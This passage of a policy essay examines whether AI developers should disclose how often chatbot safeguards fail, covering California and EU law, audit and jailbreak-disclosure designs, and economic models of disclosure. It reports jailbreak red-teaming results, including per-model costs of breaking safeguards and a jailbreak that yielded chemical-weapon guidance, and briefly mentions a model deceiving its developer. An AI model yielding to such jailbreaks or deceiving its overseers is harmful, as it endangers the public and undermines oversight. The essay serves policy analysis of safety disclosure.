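The June draft came closer to requiring a failure rate. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), the draft would have required companies to assess how likely each harm was, taking into account "empirical data from actual use". A company would have struggled to do that without estimating how often its chatbot failed in real conversations. The draft would also have given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data.

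Amendments late in the session removed these provisions. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists two sets, dated 17 and 28 August. The first removed the Attorney General's annual report and replaced the duty to assess the likelihood of harm with a duty to summarize whatever evaluations the company had done. The second ended the requirement to send every full audit report to the Attorney General. In mid-September, GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) listed the bill as law but still described the Attorney General's annual public report.

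The final law also contains two versions of the section on audits, and a separate bill, AB 1405, determines which one applies. That bill creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). It became law on 9 September 2026 and should take effect on 1 January 2027, in time to trigger the shorter version, which omits the longer version's requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury. AB 1405 itself requires a signed statement that the auditor followed its rules.

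### Incident reports for powerful models

SB 243 and SB 1119 deal with people who use chatbots for company or support. Another California law, SB 53, deals with catastrophes and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, defined by the computing power used in training, and places most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and the results, which they can do in a system card. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A developer could therefore publish the attack success rate for each of its safeguards, or just a paragraph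 concluding that they were adequate.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state keeps the reports out of public records and, from 2027, publishes an annual summary without names.

Few safeguard failures would qualify as critical safety incidents under SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A critical safety incident usually involves actual harm, such as an injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. One user's suicide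 would not qualify, and the Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026, which caused no known injuries, probably would not either.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It doesn't require them to report how often their safeguards fail.

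The European Union's rules cover smaller harms. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| Incident | Deadline under the EU code |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
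| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Under the code, a developer might have to report even a single user's suicide to the EU's AI Office if it had good reason to suspect that its model had contributed to the death. California's SB 53 would not require a report.

SB 1119 has a weaker rule for the same situation. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, but it doesn't have to tell the state.

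Developers that sign the EU code also send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, including evaluation results and a description of the safeguards. These reports may well include attack success rates. But the code doesn't require every developer to use the same measure, and the public may see only a summary.

### The EU's error rate for content moderation

The EU's Digital Services Act does require companies to report an error rate. Under Article 15, all but the smallest online services must publish regular reports on how they moderate content. Services that use automated tools must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" for those tools. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also break down the accuracy figures by language.

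These platforms began filing reports in 2023, at first without a common format. The Act doesn't define an error, and the definition a platform chooses can greatly change its reported error rate. Suppose an automated tool removes 1,000,000 posts, users appeal 20,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 10,000. The error rate is 1% if the platform divides the reversals by all removals, and 50% if it divides them by appeals. If staff recheck a random sample of the removed posts, they may find an error rate of 4%, because the sample includes wrongful removals that users never appealed.

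All three figures measure false alarms, the equivalent of a chatbot's false refusals, and exclude harmful posts that the tool left up. A platform could therefore report a very low error rate while missing most of the harmful material. To estimate how much it missed, the platform would have to check posts that it had not removed, most of which would be harmless.

The European Commission has since introduced a standard template, which covers data from July 2025 onwards. The template makes the reports easier to compare, but two platforms' error rates are comparable only if both also look for mistakes in the same way.

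Article 15 probably does not cover a chatbot's replies. The Act defines content moderation as action against illegal or rule-breaking material "provided by recipients of the service", meaning its users. A filter that screens users' messages to a chatbot might fit that definition, but one that screens the replies fits it less well, because the company's own model generates them.

The European Commission can designate a service as a very large search engine once it has 45 million monthly EU users. Designation brings stricter duties but doesn't change the definition of content moderation. In 2025, OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, is a harder case because X is already a designated platform and Grok's public replies appear there as posts, often at a user's request. Even if X had to count those posts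 in its error rate, Grok's private conversations would raise the same problem as ChatGPT's.

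## The case for mandatory public disclosure

Even where these laws apply, a parent can't find out how often a chatbot responds badly to a suicidal teenager. Supporters of mandatory public disclosure want developers to measure this in a consistent way and publish the results regularly. They argue that outsiders can't work out the figure themselves and that companies have little reason to volunteer it.

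### What supporters have asked for

In a New York Times essay in October 2025, Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, asked the company for proof that it had made ChatGPT safer. Two weeks earlier, Sam Altman had announced that OpenAI had "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental-health problems and would allow erotic content for verified adults. In the syndicated version, DT Next's *Moral hazard*, Adler asks OpenAI to publish regular reports on mental-health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit already do for other kinds of safety data. He adds that laws may also be needed.

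When OpenAI released its estimates of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning or psychosis, Adler objected that it did so "without comparison to rates from the past few months" (quoted in Deepfake Watch). But quarterly estimates of this kind would mostly track the mental health of ChatGPT's users. To track the safeguards, the reports would also need to give the share of these conversations in which the safeguards failed.

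A week later, three former federal consumer-protection officials made a related complaint in a post for Georgetown Law (2025). They wrote that "single snapshots based on self-selected metrics" were not enough, and asked for consistent criteria and measurements over time. OpenAI had not committed to a schedule for later figures and had warned that they might not be comparable with these. The post also called for public incident logs, complaint statistics and test results released before launch. The former officials doubted that companies would adopt measures that might cost them revenue, so they addressed policymakers as well.

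In December 2025, a group of attorneys general sent 13 AI companies a letter that repeated several of these requests almost word for word (Attorneys General, 2025). They also asked the companies to let outside researchers test products before release and publish their findings without the companies' approval. They warned that inadequate safeguards might violate existing state laws, and gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to the changes.

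Several proposals from 2026 would create new legal duties. In April, the American Medical Association urged Congress to mandate safety monitoring and adverse-event reports for mental-health chatbots. Its chief executive, John Whyte, argued in *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can’t wait* that developers should also have to track how their products perform. Neither asked for failure rates to be made public. *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, came closer, asking Congress to require safety tests for minors and public reports of the results.

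A Virginia bill, HB 635, would have made companies publish their safety test findings, an anonymised catalogue of harmful incidents, and regular figures on matters such as crisis referrals. The legislature sent the bill to its technology commission, JCOTS, for study. The commission's report, *AI Chatbots* (2026), describes the figures as quarterly, while the bill-tracking service BillTrack50 describes them as semiannual. The commission recommended new legislation. Under one of its options, companies would report "inappropriate model responses to crisis situations", a type of safeguard failure, to two state agencies but not to the public.

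### Results with and without safeguards

A failure rate doesn't measure how much a model could help with weapons or other serious crimes once someone gets past its safeguards. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, therefore argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that developers should test both what each model can do without safeguards and what it does with them.

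*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter account of the idea, illustrates it with four models that were current at the time. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry from questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

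| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

The last three models had about the same failure rate, but a jailbreak of o1 could have done more damage because o1 could provide considerably more chemistry knowledge than the other two. Failure rates alone don't measure this difference.

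FAR.AI proposes only partial public disclosure. Developers would have to give their full results to approved government bodies, while the public would get a minimum, such as whether a model had crossed a set danger threshold.

### Why outsiders can't measure it themselves

Suppose a school wants to choose between two chatbots, one that fails in 1% of conversations about suicide and one that fails in 3%. It runs 100 realistic test conversations with each. The worse chatbot should fail about three times and the better one about once, but in roughly 22% of such trials, the better chatbot would by chance fail at least as often as the worse one. A parent who tried a handful of conversations would probably see no failures from either.

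Researchers have more time and skill, but they lack the data. MIT Media Lab's *The chatbot delusion crisis* describes a team that had no special access to company records, so it had chatbots play troubled users and talk to other chatbots. Simulations like these can show how a conversation goes wrong, but not how often this happens to real people.

Other researchers have collected real conversations from people who came to harm. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes studies of nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people. The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that supplied some of the material, has gathered almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals. Most involve ChatGPT, but ChatGPT also has far more users than most of its rivals. Nobody can tell from these accounts whether it is more dangerous without knowing how many similar conversations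 ended well.

Developers can draw a sample from all their conversations. According to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, OpenAI's safety team did this after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, to estimate how many users showed signs of psychosis or emotional attachment. Supporters can therefore argue that a disclosure requirement would extend work that large developers already do.

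Publishing the same measure repeatedly would also show whether safeguards are improving. OpenAI's 65% fall in bad replies in 2025 and its 50% improvement in safe responses in 2026 came from different kinds of test, so readers can't combine them into a trend. If a company used the same definition for three quarters in a row and reported failure rates of 3%, 2.5% and 2.6%, readers could see that the rate fell and then levelled off.

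### When competition would be enough

Economic theory gives a reason to expect companies to publish these figures without a law. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that when sellers can prove the quality of their products at no cost, buyers can treat silence as a sign of poor quality.

Suppose four firms sell chatbots that fail in 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% of conversations about suicide. Buyers know these are the four rates but not which firm has which. If every firm stays silent, buyers assume the average, 2.5%, for each. The safest firm can look better by publishing its 1% rate. Buyers then know the remaining firms average 3%, so the 2% firm has a reason to publish, and then the 3% firm does too.

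| Failure rates of the silent firms | What buyers assume about each | Next firm to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% | 2.5% | The 1% firm |
| 2%, 3%, 4% | 3% | The 2% firm |
| 3%, 4% | 3.5% | The 3% firm |
| 4% | 4% | None |

The firm with a 3% failure rate publishes its figure, even though it is worse than average, because buyers would otherwise assume the rate was 3.5%. The firm with a 4% rate gains nothing by staying silent, since buyers can work out its rate. If the AI market behaved like this, a mandate would add very little.

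The theory works best for a company that already publishes regularly. If OpenAI released a failure rate for three quarters and skipped the fourth, everyone would know it could have produced the figure and would suspect bad news. This is a good reason to adopt Adler's quarterly schedule even without a law. But the AI market differs in other ways from the one the theory describes.

### Why AI companies may stay silent

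The theory holds only if buyers think worse of a firm that publishes nothing. If they kept assuming a 2.5% failure rate for any such firm, the 1% and 2% firms would publish and the two worst would not. Publishing could even lose a firm customers. A customer who had never thought about these failures might read that one chatbot fails in 1% of conversations about suicide and switch to a rival that fails in 4% but doesn't publish its rate.

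There is some evidence that AI companies lose little by saying nothing about safety. When Bowen and colleagues reviewed safety reports in early 2025, they found no safety evaluation in the document for DeepSeek's V3 model. DeepSeek still became prominent. Adler recounts that Altman called it an invigorating competitor and promised to bring some of OpenAI's releases forward. The missing evaluation doesn't seem to have held DeepSeek back, though this is only one case and people had other reasons to be interested in the company.

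Some buyers may not want the lowest failure rate. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that teenagers may be drawn to chatbots with fewer safeguards, and points to the popularity of companion chatbots that allow romantic or sexual roleplay. When people use AI to make weapons, most of the potential victims aren't the developer's customers, so a developer that prevents more misuse may not sell more subscriptions.

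Buyers also need figures they can check. If buyers can't check them, the 4% firm can claim 1%, or choose a test easy enough that it does fail only 1% of the time. Buyers then have reason to ignore everyone's figures, and the honest 1% firm gains nothing by publishing. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes a post in which Adler warned that AI companies tend to release analyses that make them look good.

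By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had reported better scores for GPT-6 Astra on its own tests for users under 18. In October, the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", partly because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional. Both assessments could be right, since a product can improve and still be unsafe. But parents had no independently checked failure rate to help them judge how serious the remaining problem was.

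Finally, the theory assumes that buyers know each firm has measured its failure rate. Suppose three more firms have never measured theirs, and buyers can't tell them apart from firms that are hiding a bad result. Buyers assume an average of 2.5% for an unmeasured firm. After the 1% and 2% firms publish, five silent firms remain, and the average that buyers assume for them is:

(3% + 4% + 2.5% + 2.5% + 2.5%) / 5 = 2.9%

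The 3% firm would now look worse if it published, so it and the 4% firm both stay silent. The two worst results remain hidden even though every buyer has reasoned correctly.

A developer may not have measured how often its safeguards fail. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reporting for the New York Times, found that OpenAI's investigators at one point looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or distress. Buyers could have inferred little from OpenAI's silence about self-harm at that time, because the company did not yet know the scale of the problem.

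Companies can also abandon voluntary promises. Adler writes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeared to break commitments to release safety-test results before major launches. JCOTS similarly found that voluntary commitments in social media had mostly failed to address harms and that a lack of public data had delayed action.

### The strongest version

Supporters concede several points. Adler admits that the platform reports he wants OpenAI to imitate are imperfect. Bowen and colleagues accept that security concerns can justify withholding some details. They also accept that tests of a safeguarded model give only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could cause, because new jailbreaks keep appearing. JCOTS acknowledges that there is little evidence yet on how particular chatbot designs affect whole populations, and that lawmakers would be trying untested remedies.

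A teenager looking for a chatbot with weak safeguards could use the published figures to pick the one with the highest failure rate, although parents and schools could use the same figures to block it.

The case for mandatory public disclosure is strongest for safeguards against self-harm in ordinary use. The people at risk are the product's users, and an overall failure rate reveals little that would help anyone defeat a safeguard. The case for full publication is weaker for safeguards against weapons misuse, where even FAR.AI would send the detailed results to governments.

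A strong version of the rule would address each reason for silence. It would require every large developer to measure and publish its failure rate, since a duty to publish only existing results might discourage companies from measuring. It would cover the finished product, define the rate as a share of conversations about suicide, and require developers to report false refusals alongside missed harm. An outside auditor would regrade a random sample of conversations so that the firm with a 4% failure rate couldn't report 1%. None of the proposals above includes all of these parts.

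The rule would also need to allow for better measurement, since a developer that got better at detecting bad replies would report a higher failure rate even if its chatbot hadn't changed. In the quarter when it changed methods, the developer could publish the rate under both the old method and the new one, so that readers could see how much of the increase came from the change in method.

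## The case for telling regulators and auditors but not the public

A developer could measure its failure rate every quarter and have an outside auditor regrade a sample without ever publishing the number. Officials or independent auditors would see the detailed results, and everyone else would get a summary or a verdict. California has chosen a similar approach for the audits that SB 1119 requires.

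The main argument for confidentiality is that detailed failure data would help people who want to misuse a model. Confidential disclosure also lets auditors read real conversations with suicidal users, which no company should publish, and a company may be franker about its failures with someone who won't publicise them.

### Three designs

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report to governments, other developers and independent experts. All three groups would receive safety test results, accounts of harmful incidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards. Only governments would also learn how a company had trained its models. A developer would see its rivals' reports only if it contributed its own. To protect reputations, reports to rivals and experts could omit the company's name, so an expert who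 learned of a serious safeguard failure might not know whose it was.

The scheme could be voluntary or required by law. Kolt and colleagues worry that a legal duty to disclose test results might discourage some developers from testing rigorously. They therefore suggest protecting companies from some of the liability their reports could create, and penalising those that misreport.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the detailed information to independent auditors. It argues that publication alone can't create justified trust, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Auditors would examine models and internal records and interview staff, and their audits would cover self-harm as well as deliberate misuse. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full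 report. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary was fair.

The summary would include one of four assurance levels, which show how much the auditor had to take on trust. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Steven Adler, who asked OpenAI for regular public reports, is a co-author of the paper. Co-authors didn't necessarily endorse every claim, but his involvement suggests that someone can want both audits and publication.

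The third design, from *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), deals only with jailbreaks. Developers would first accept reports from outside researchers year-round and publish their criteria for grading severity. Later, an independent clearinghouse would take over. It would grade each jailbreak and alert governments and every affected developer at the same time, under an embargo that gave the developers time to fix the problem. After that, the researcher could publish, and the clearinghouse would release statistics on each model.

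| Design | What officials would learn | What auditors or experts would learn | What the public would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible reporting | Everything reported, with company names | Test results, incidents and safeguards, possibly without names | Nothing new |
| Frontier AI auditing | The full report in some cases, or a lightly redacted one | The confidential evidence behind the company's claims | The audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions |
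| Jailbreak clearinghouse | Each jailbreak, during the embargo | Each jailbreak, if they help to grade it | General findings after the embargo, and each model's number of jailbreaks, their severity and the time taken to fix them |

None of these designs would guarantee that the public learns the residual failure rate. An audit summary could include it, but could also state only that the auditor agreed with the company that the risk was low.

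### What an attacker would learn

Someone who wants help with a weapon would gain very different things from an overall failure rate, a rate for each category of harm, and the input that defeated the safeguard.

If a company reported that 2% of jailbreak attempts succeeded, an attacker would learn that repeated attempts might work, but not what to type. Comparing several companies' rates would help the attacker more, because it would show which model to try first.

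FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) already ranks four models by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break across every subject tested, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

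An attacker could use this ranking to skip the two strong models, but it wouldn't save much money. Suppose that, without the ranking, the attacker tries the four models in random order and gives up on each after spending $300. Each strong model has a one-in-three chance of coming before both weak ones, so the average waste is:

2 × 1/3 × $300 = $200

The saving would be larger if weak models were rare. With one weak model among ten, an attacker without the ranking would waste $1,350 on average. The ranking also removes some of the failed attempts that give developers a chance to notice the attacker. On the other hand, FAR.AI says that known defences exist for every weakness it found, so a developer with a bad public score would have a reason and a way to improve.

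Failure rates by category would help an attacker more. FAR.AI reported that the cost of breaking Grok 4.5's safeguards fell to $24 for cyberattacks, from which an attacker could learn that the model is especially weak in that area.

MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, has been more cautious about what it publishes. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% on plain harmful requests to 18.65% when the testers used jailbreaks, and one of the largest increases was on weapons questions. MLCommons published an overall grade for each model but reported results by category of harm only for all eight models combined. Readers can therefore learn that jailbreaks often work on weapons questions, but not which model is most vulnerable on those questions.

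For weapons, MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than these combined results. That seems reasonable for open-weight models, since a developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. MLCommons withheld each model's results in the other categories because it couldn't calculate a proper margin of error for them. The automated grader made too many mistakes, and the test used only 24 starting prompts per category. MLCommons plans to publish those results once it can calculate the margins.

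An input that gets past a safeguard is far more dangerous to publish than either kind of rate, because an attacker can copy it and may be able to use it on several companies' models. MLCommons withholds its attack prompts and treats every decision to publish as irreversible. Releasing the prompts would also spoil the test, since developers could train their models on them. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks too, though it found that some successful jailbreaks used components anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes.

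The fear of helping attackers is therefore a very good reason to withhold inputs that get past safeguards, a fairly good reason to withhold weapons results for named models, and a weak reason to withhold an overall failure rate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, similarly says that developers can publish general information about risks without undermining security, but should first give details of a specific vulnerability to those who can fix it.

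### Self-harm is different

Concern about helping attackers is a weak reason to withhold how often self-harm safeguards fail, because few people in distress are trying to defeat those safeguards. But someone determined to get instructions for self-harm could use a published jailbreak, so developers should keep jailbreaks private in this area too.

The better reason for confidentiality is privacy. To check how often safeguards fail when users talk about self-harm, someone has to read conversations in which people describe hurting themselves or wanting to. An auditor could read them under strict rules and then publish the failure rate without the conversations.

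Publishing results for named products might also help the organisations that deal with the consequences. When MLCommons consulted child-safety experts about its results on child sexual exploitation, they said results for individual systems would be valuable to groups that respond to such abuse. Suicide-prevention services could plausibly use self-harm figures in a similar way.

Kolt and colleagues treat damage to a company's reputation as an obstacle to honest reporting, and it may well be one. But that damage would also help push a developer to improve.

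### The comparison with software flaws

Software companies and security researchers have argued about disclosure for decades. Under their usual compromise, a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the company a few months to fix it, and then publishes. In the United States, the coordination centre CERT/CC has handled such reports since 1988. It contacts the affected companies and helps arrange the delay before publication, and no single company can suppress a finding forever.

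Developers have good reason to fix a flaw before disclosing it publicly. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, cites earlier research showing that attacks on a flaw could increase by several orders of magnitude after its disclosure. But Mosk's own results suggest that companies can disclose many more flaws without causing more attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. These firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

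The number of flaws that attackers exploited didn't change, so the share exploited within a month of disclosure fell from 1.4% to roughly 0.5%. This is evidence against assuming that more disclosure must mean more attacks. It doesn't prove that disclosure is harmless, because Anthropic had chosen which firms got access and Mosk couldn't see whether users installed the fixes.

Anthropic notes that jailbreaks are generally harder to find and patch than software flaws, and that making a model completely immune to them is probably impossible. Google has said that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it doesn't think disclosure programmes are the right solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. If Google is right, requiring researchers to wait for a complete fix before publishing could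 silence them indefinitely, so the embargo would need a time limit.

The software precedent supports a delay before publishing the details of an attack, but not permanent secrecy about how well a product performs. Public records of software flaws name the affected company and rate each flaw's severity. An AI developer could likewise report 12 serious jailbreaks in a quarter without explaining how any of them worked.

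### Whether officials could use the data

Confidential reports are useful only if someone competent reads them and can act on them. Kolt and colleagues say the officials who receive them would need technical skill, legal authority, independence and the ability to keep secrets, and admit that governments would have to build much of this capacity. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents would cost a US agency billions of dollars over ten years, although they expect the benefits to be far larger.

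The California report by Bommasani and colleagues lists conditions for reporting harmful events effectively, and most apply equally to failure rates. The agency needs enough staff to review the reports, the reports have to reach people with the relevant expertise, and officials must be able to change the requirements easily. The report also recommends starting with a narrow set of harms so that important information doesn't get lost. A regulator might begin with one precisely defined failure rate for self-harm safeguards instead of asking for every test a company has run.

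Reporting also works best when companies and regulators both want to deal with the risk, a condition that is harder to meet. A developer and a government both want to prevent a chemical attack, but a developer with a high failure rate for its self-harm safeguards may prefer that the regulator never find out.

Private auditors would reduce the dependence on government expertise, but the companies they examine may also pay them. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditing after the Enron scandal.

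### What confidentiality can hide

If a regulator did nothing after learning that a chatbot failed in 4% of conversations about suicide, the public could not tell that the company or the regulator had performed badly.

Confidentiality agreements already have a similar effect on jailbreak research. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's reward programme for weapons-related jailbreaks bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even after they have been resolved, and that OpenAI's agreement covers all findings. Developers also decide for themselves how severe a jailbreak is, often by criteria they don't publish. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence of a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

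Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks is much more open, letting researchers take part without a confidentiality agreement and publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. Anthropic set it up after the US government intervened over Fable 5, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between its two programmes to outside pressure. If they are right, keeping failures confidential could remove some of the pressure on companies to fix them.

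The public also can't check a favourable verdict without seeing the evidence. In announcing Fable 5's return, Anthropic said researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". The announcement didn't include the results behind that judgement.

Even the rules for government testing can stay secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House hadn't released the voluntary testing framework it had finalised in August. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

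A government agency can handle sensitive tests and still publish some of what it learns. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is a public analysis of two years of tests on advanced models. But a parent can't use trends across many models to judge how one chatbot performs.

Giving vetted researchers access would allow more checking without releasing the dangerous material. MLCommons keeps its prompts, the models' replies and its scoring records for authorised auditors and researchers to examine. So far, though, the only outside check it describes is a member organisation's review of its attacks. A company's terms of service may allow it to ban or sue researchers who test its products without permission. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbour, a promise that companies wouldn't punish good-faith safety research.

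Giving researchers access to a company's confidential records wouldn't be enough if they had to keep their conclusions secret. A workable rule could let them recalculate the company's failure rate from those records and publish their own figure, but forbid them to release the conversations or any input that still got past the safeguards.

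## The case against a mandate

Even a rule that kept the conversations secret and published only the failure rate would legally require developers to measure and report. Critics object to such a requirement on several grounds, including its cost and conflict with the US Constitution. Several of their arguments are stronger against a broad or badly drafted mandate than against a narrow one.

### Cost and scope

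In 2025, TechNet, a technology trade group, and a coalition of other trade groups opposed California's SB 243, which then still required outside audits and two annual counts. *SB 243* (2025), the Assembly's analysis of the July draft, quotes their argument that the bill defined companion chatbots so broadly that it covered general-purpose models. They said a chatbot that ran a mock job interview might count as meeting "a user's social needs", and one that could draw on earlier questions might count as sustaining a relationship. They argued that reports and audits for these products would add significant costs without making users much safer.

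The coalition also opposed letting individuals sue, because a company could end up in court over a glitch that delayed one required notice. It wanted the Attorney General to be the only enforcer, so that companies could ask one regulator what the law required.

Cost is a serious problem for small developers, because the number of conversations a company has to check depends mostly on the precision it needs, not on how many users it has. If the true failure rate is about 1%, measuring it to within half a percentage point requires a sample of about:

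1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 1,500 conversations

Experts would need about 250 hours to read 1,500 conversations about suicide at ten minutes each, and finding the conversations would take more work. OpenAI could easily afford this, but a five-person start-up might struggle to, and might not have that many such conversations in a year.

The coalition's argument is much weaker for the largest general-purpose products. The same Assembly analysis cites a Southern California teenager who took his own life after confiding in ChatGPT. It also reports that Character.ai, a leading companion app, has more than 20 million users. Roughly 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal planning on ChatGPT each week, a number equal to about 6% of Character.ai's users. A mandate that covered only products sold as companions would miss most of these ChatGPT users, so exempting small companies makes more sense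 than exempting general-purpose chatbots.

California compromised with the trade groups. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) notes that the final law excludes customer-service bots, some video-game characters and stand-alone voice assistants, but lets injured people sue for at least $1,000. The Forum expects companies to remain unsure which general-purpose products the law covers.

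The dispute over scope continued in 2026. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were trying to shape state chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products.

### Why companies might test less

A mandate could leave the public knowing less if companies avoided tests whose results they would have to publish. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) presents an economic model of this problem. Each firm starts out not knowing how dangerous its product is and can pay to find out. Buyers can't tell whether a silent firm has run a test. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good results and hides bad ones, whereas a mandate requires it to publish whatever it finds.

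In one of their examples (dollar signs added), a product costs nothing to make. Nine in ten customers value it at $5, and the rest value it at $7. It has a 25% chance of causing $4 of harm per buyer and a 75% chance of causing $6, so the expected harm is $5.50. Testing costs half the firms $0.20 per potential customer and the other half $1.

Suppose firms have to publish their test results. A firm that doesn't test can sell only to the customers who value the product at $7. They will pay $1.50, which comes to $0.15 per potential customer. A firm that tests and gets good results can sell to everyone for $1. If the results are bad, it can sell only to a tenth of the market for $1, and earns $0.10 per potential customer. On average, a firm that tests earns about $0.33 before paying for the test, or $0.18 more than one that doesn't. The cheapest test costs $0.20, so no firm tests.

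If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that gets bad test results can stay silent, and buyers can't tell it apart from firms that never tested. Buyers then assume an average harm of $5.71 for any silent firm, and a silent firm earns $0.13.

| Per potential customer | Firms must publish | Firms may stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Profit without a test | $0.15 | $0.13 |
| Average profit with a test, before its cost | $0.33 | $0.35 |
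| What the test is worth to the firm | $0.18 | $0.22 |
| Firms that test | None | Those that can test for $0.20 |

Some firms now test, and those with good results publish them, so more customers can buy a product worth its price and risk. After subtracting the harm and the cost of testing, the benefit to society rises from $0.15 to about $0.16 per potential customer.

The result reverses if the chance of good news is 80%. Firms with cheap tests then run them under either rule, so mandatory publication does not reduce the information they gather, and it helps customers avoid the worse products. The benefit is $0.79 with the mandate and $0.70 without it. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better.

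In one model, firms test voluntarily because good news attracts customers. If chatbot users mostly ignore safety results, as supporters of a mandate argue, voluntary disclosure also gives companies little reason to test. At one point, OpenAI's investigators weren't looking for signs of self-harm, even though no law would have required the company to publish what they found.

A mandate could require developers to measure how often their safeguards fail, as well as to publish the results. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate what firms find out, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. US rules, for example, require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last.

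A chatbot law could leave similar gaps. If it required companies to publish a failure rate for conversations about suicide but not eating disorders, and also to publish any other test they ran, they would have a reason not to study eating disorders. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring companies to publish only the measurements specified in the law, and letting them keep their other research private or show it to an auditor. California's SB 1119 is riskier because it requires a summary of whatever evaluations a company has done, so a company that tests less has less to report.

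### Published failures as evidence

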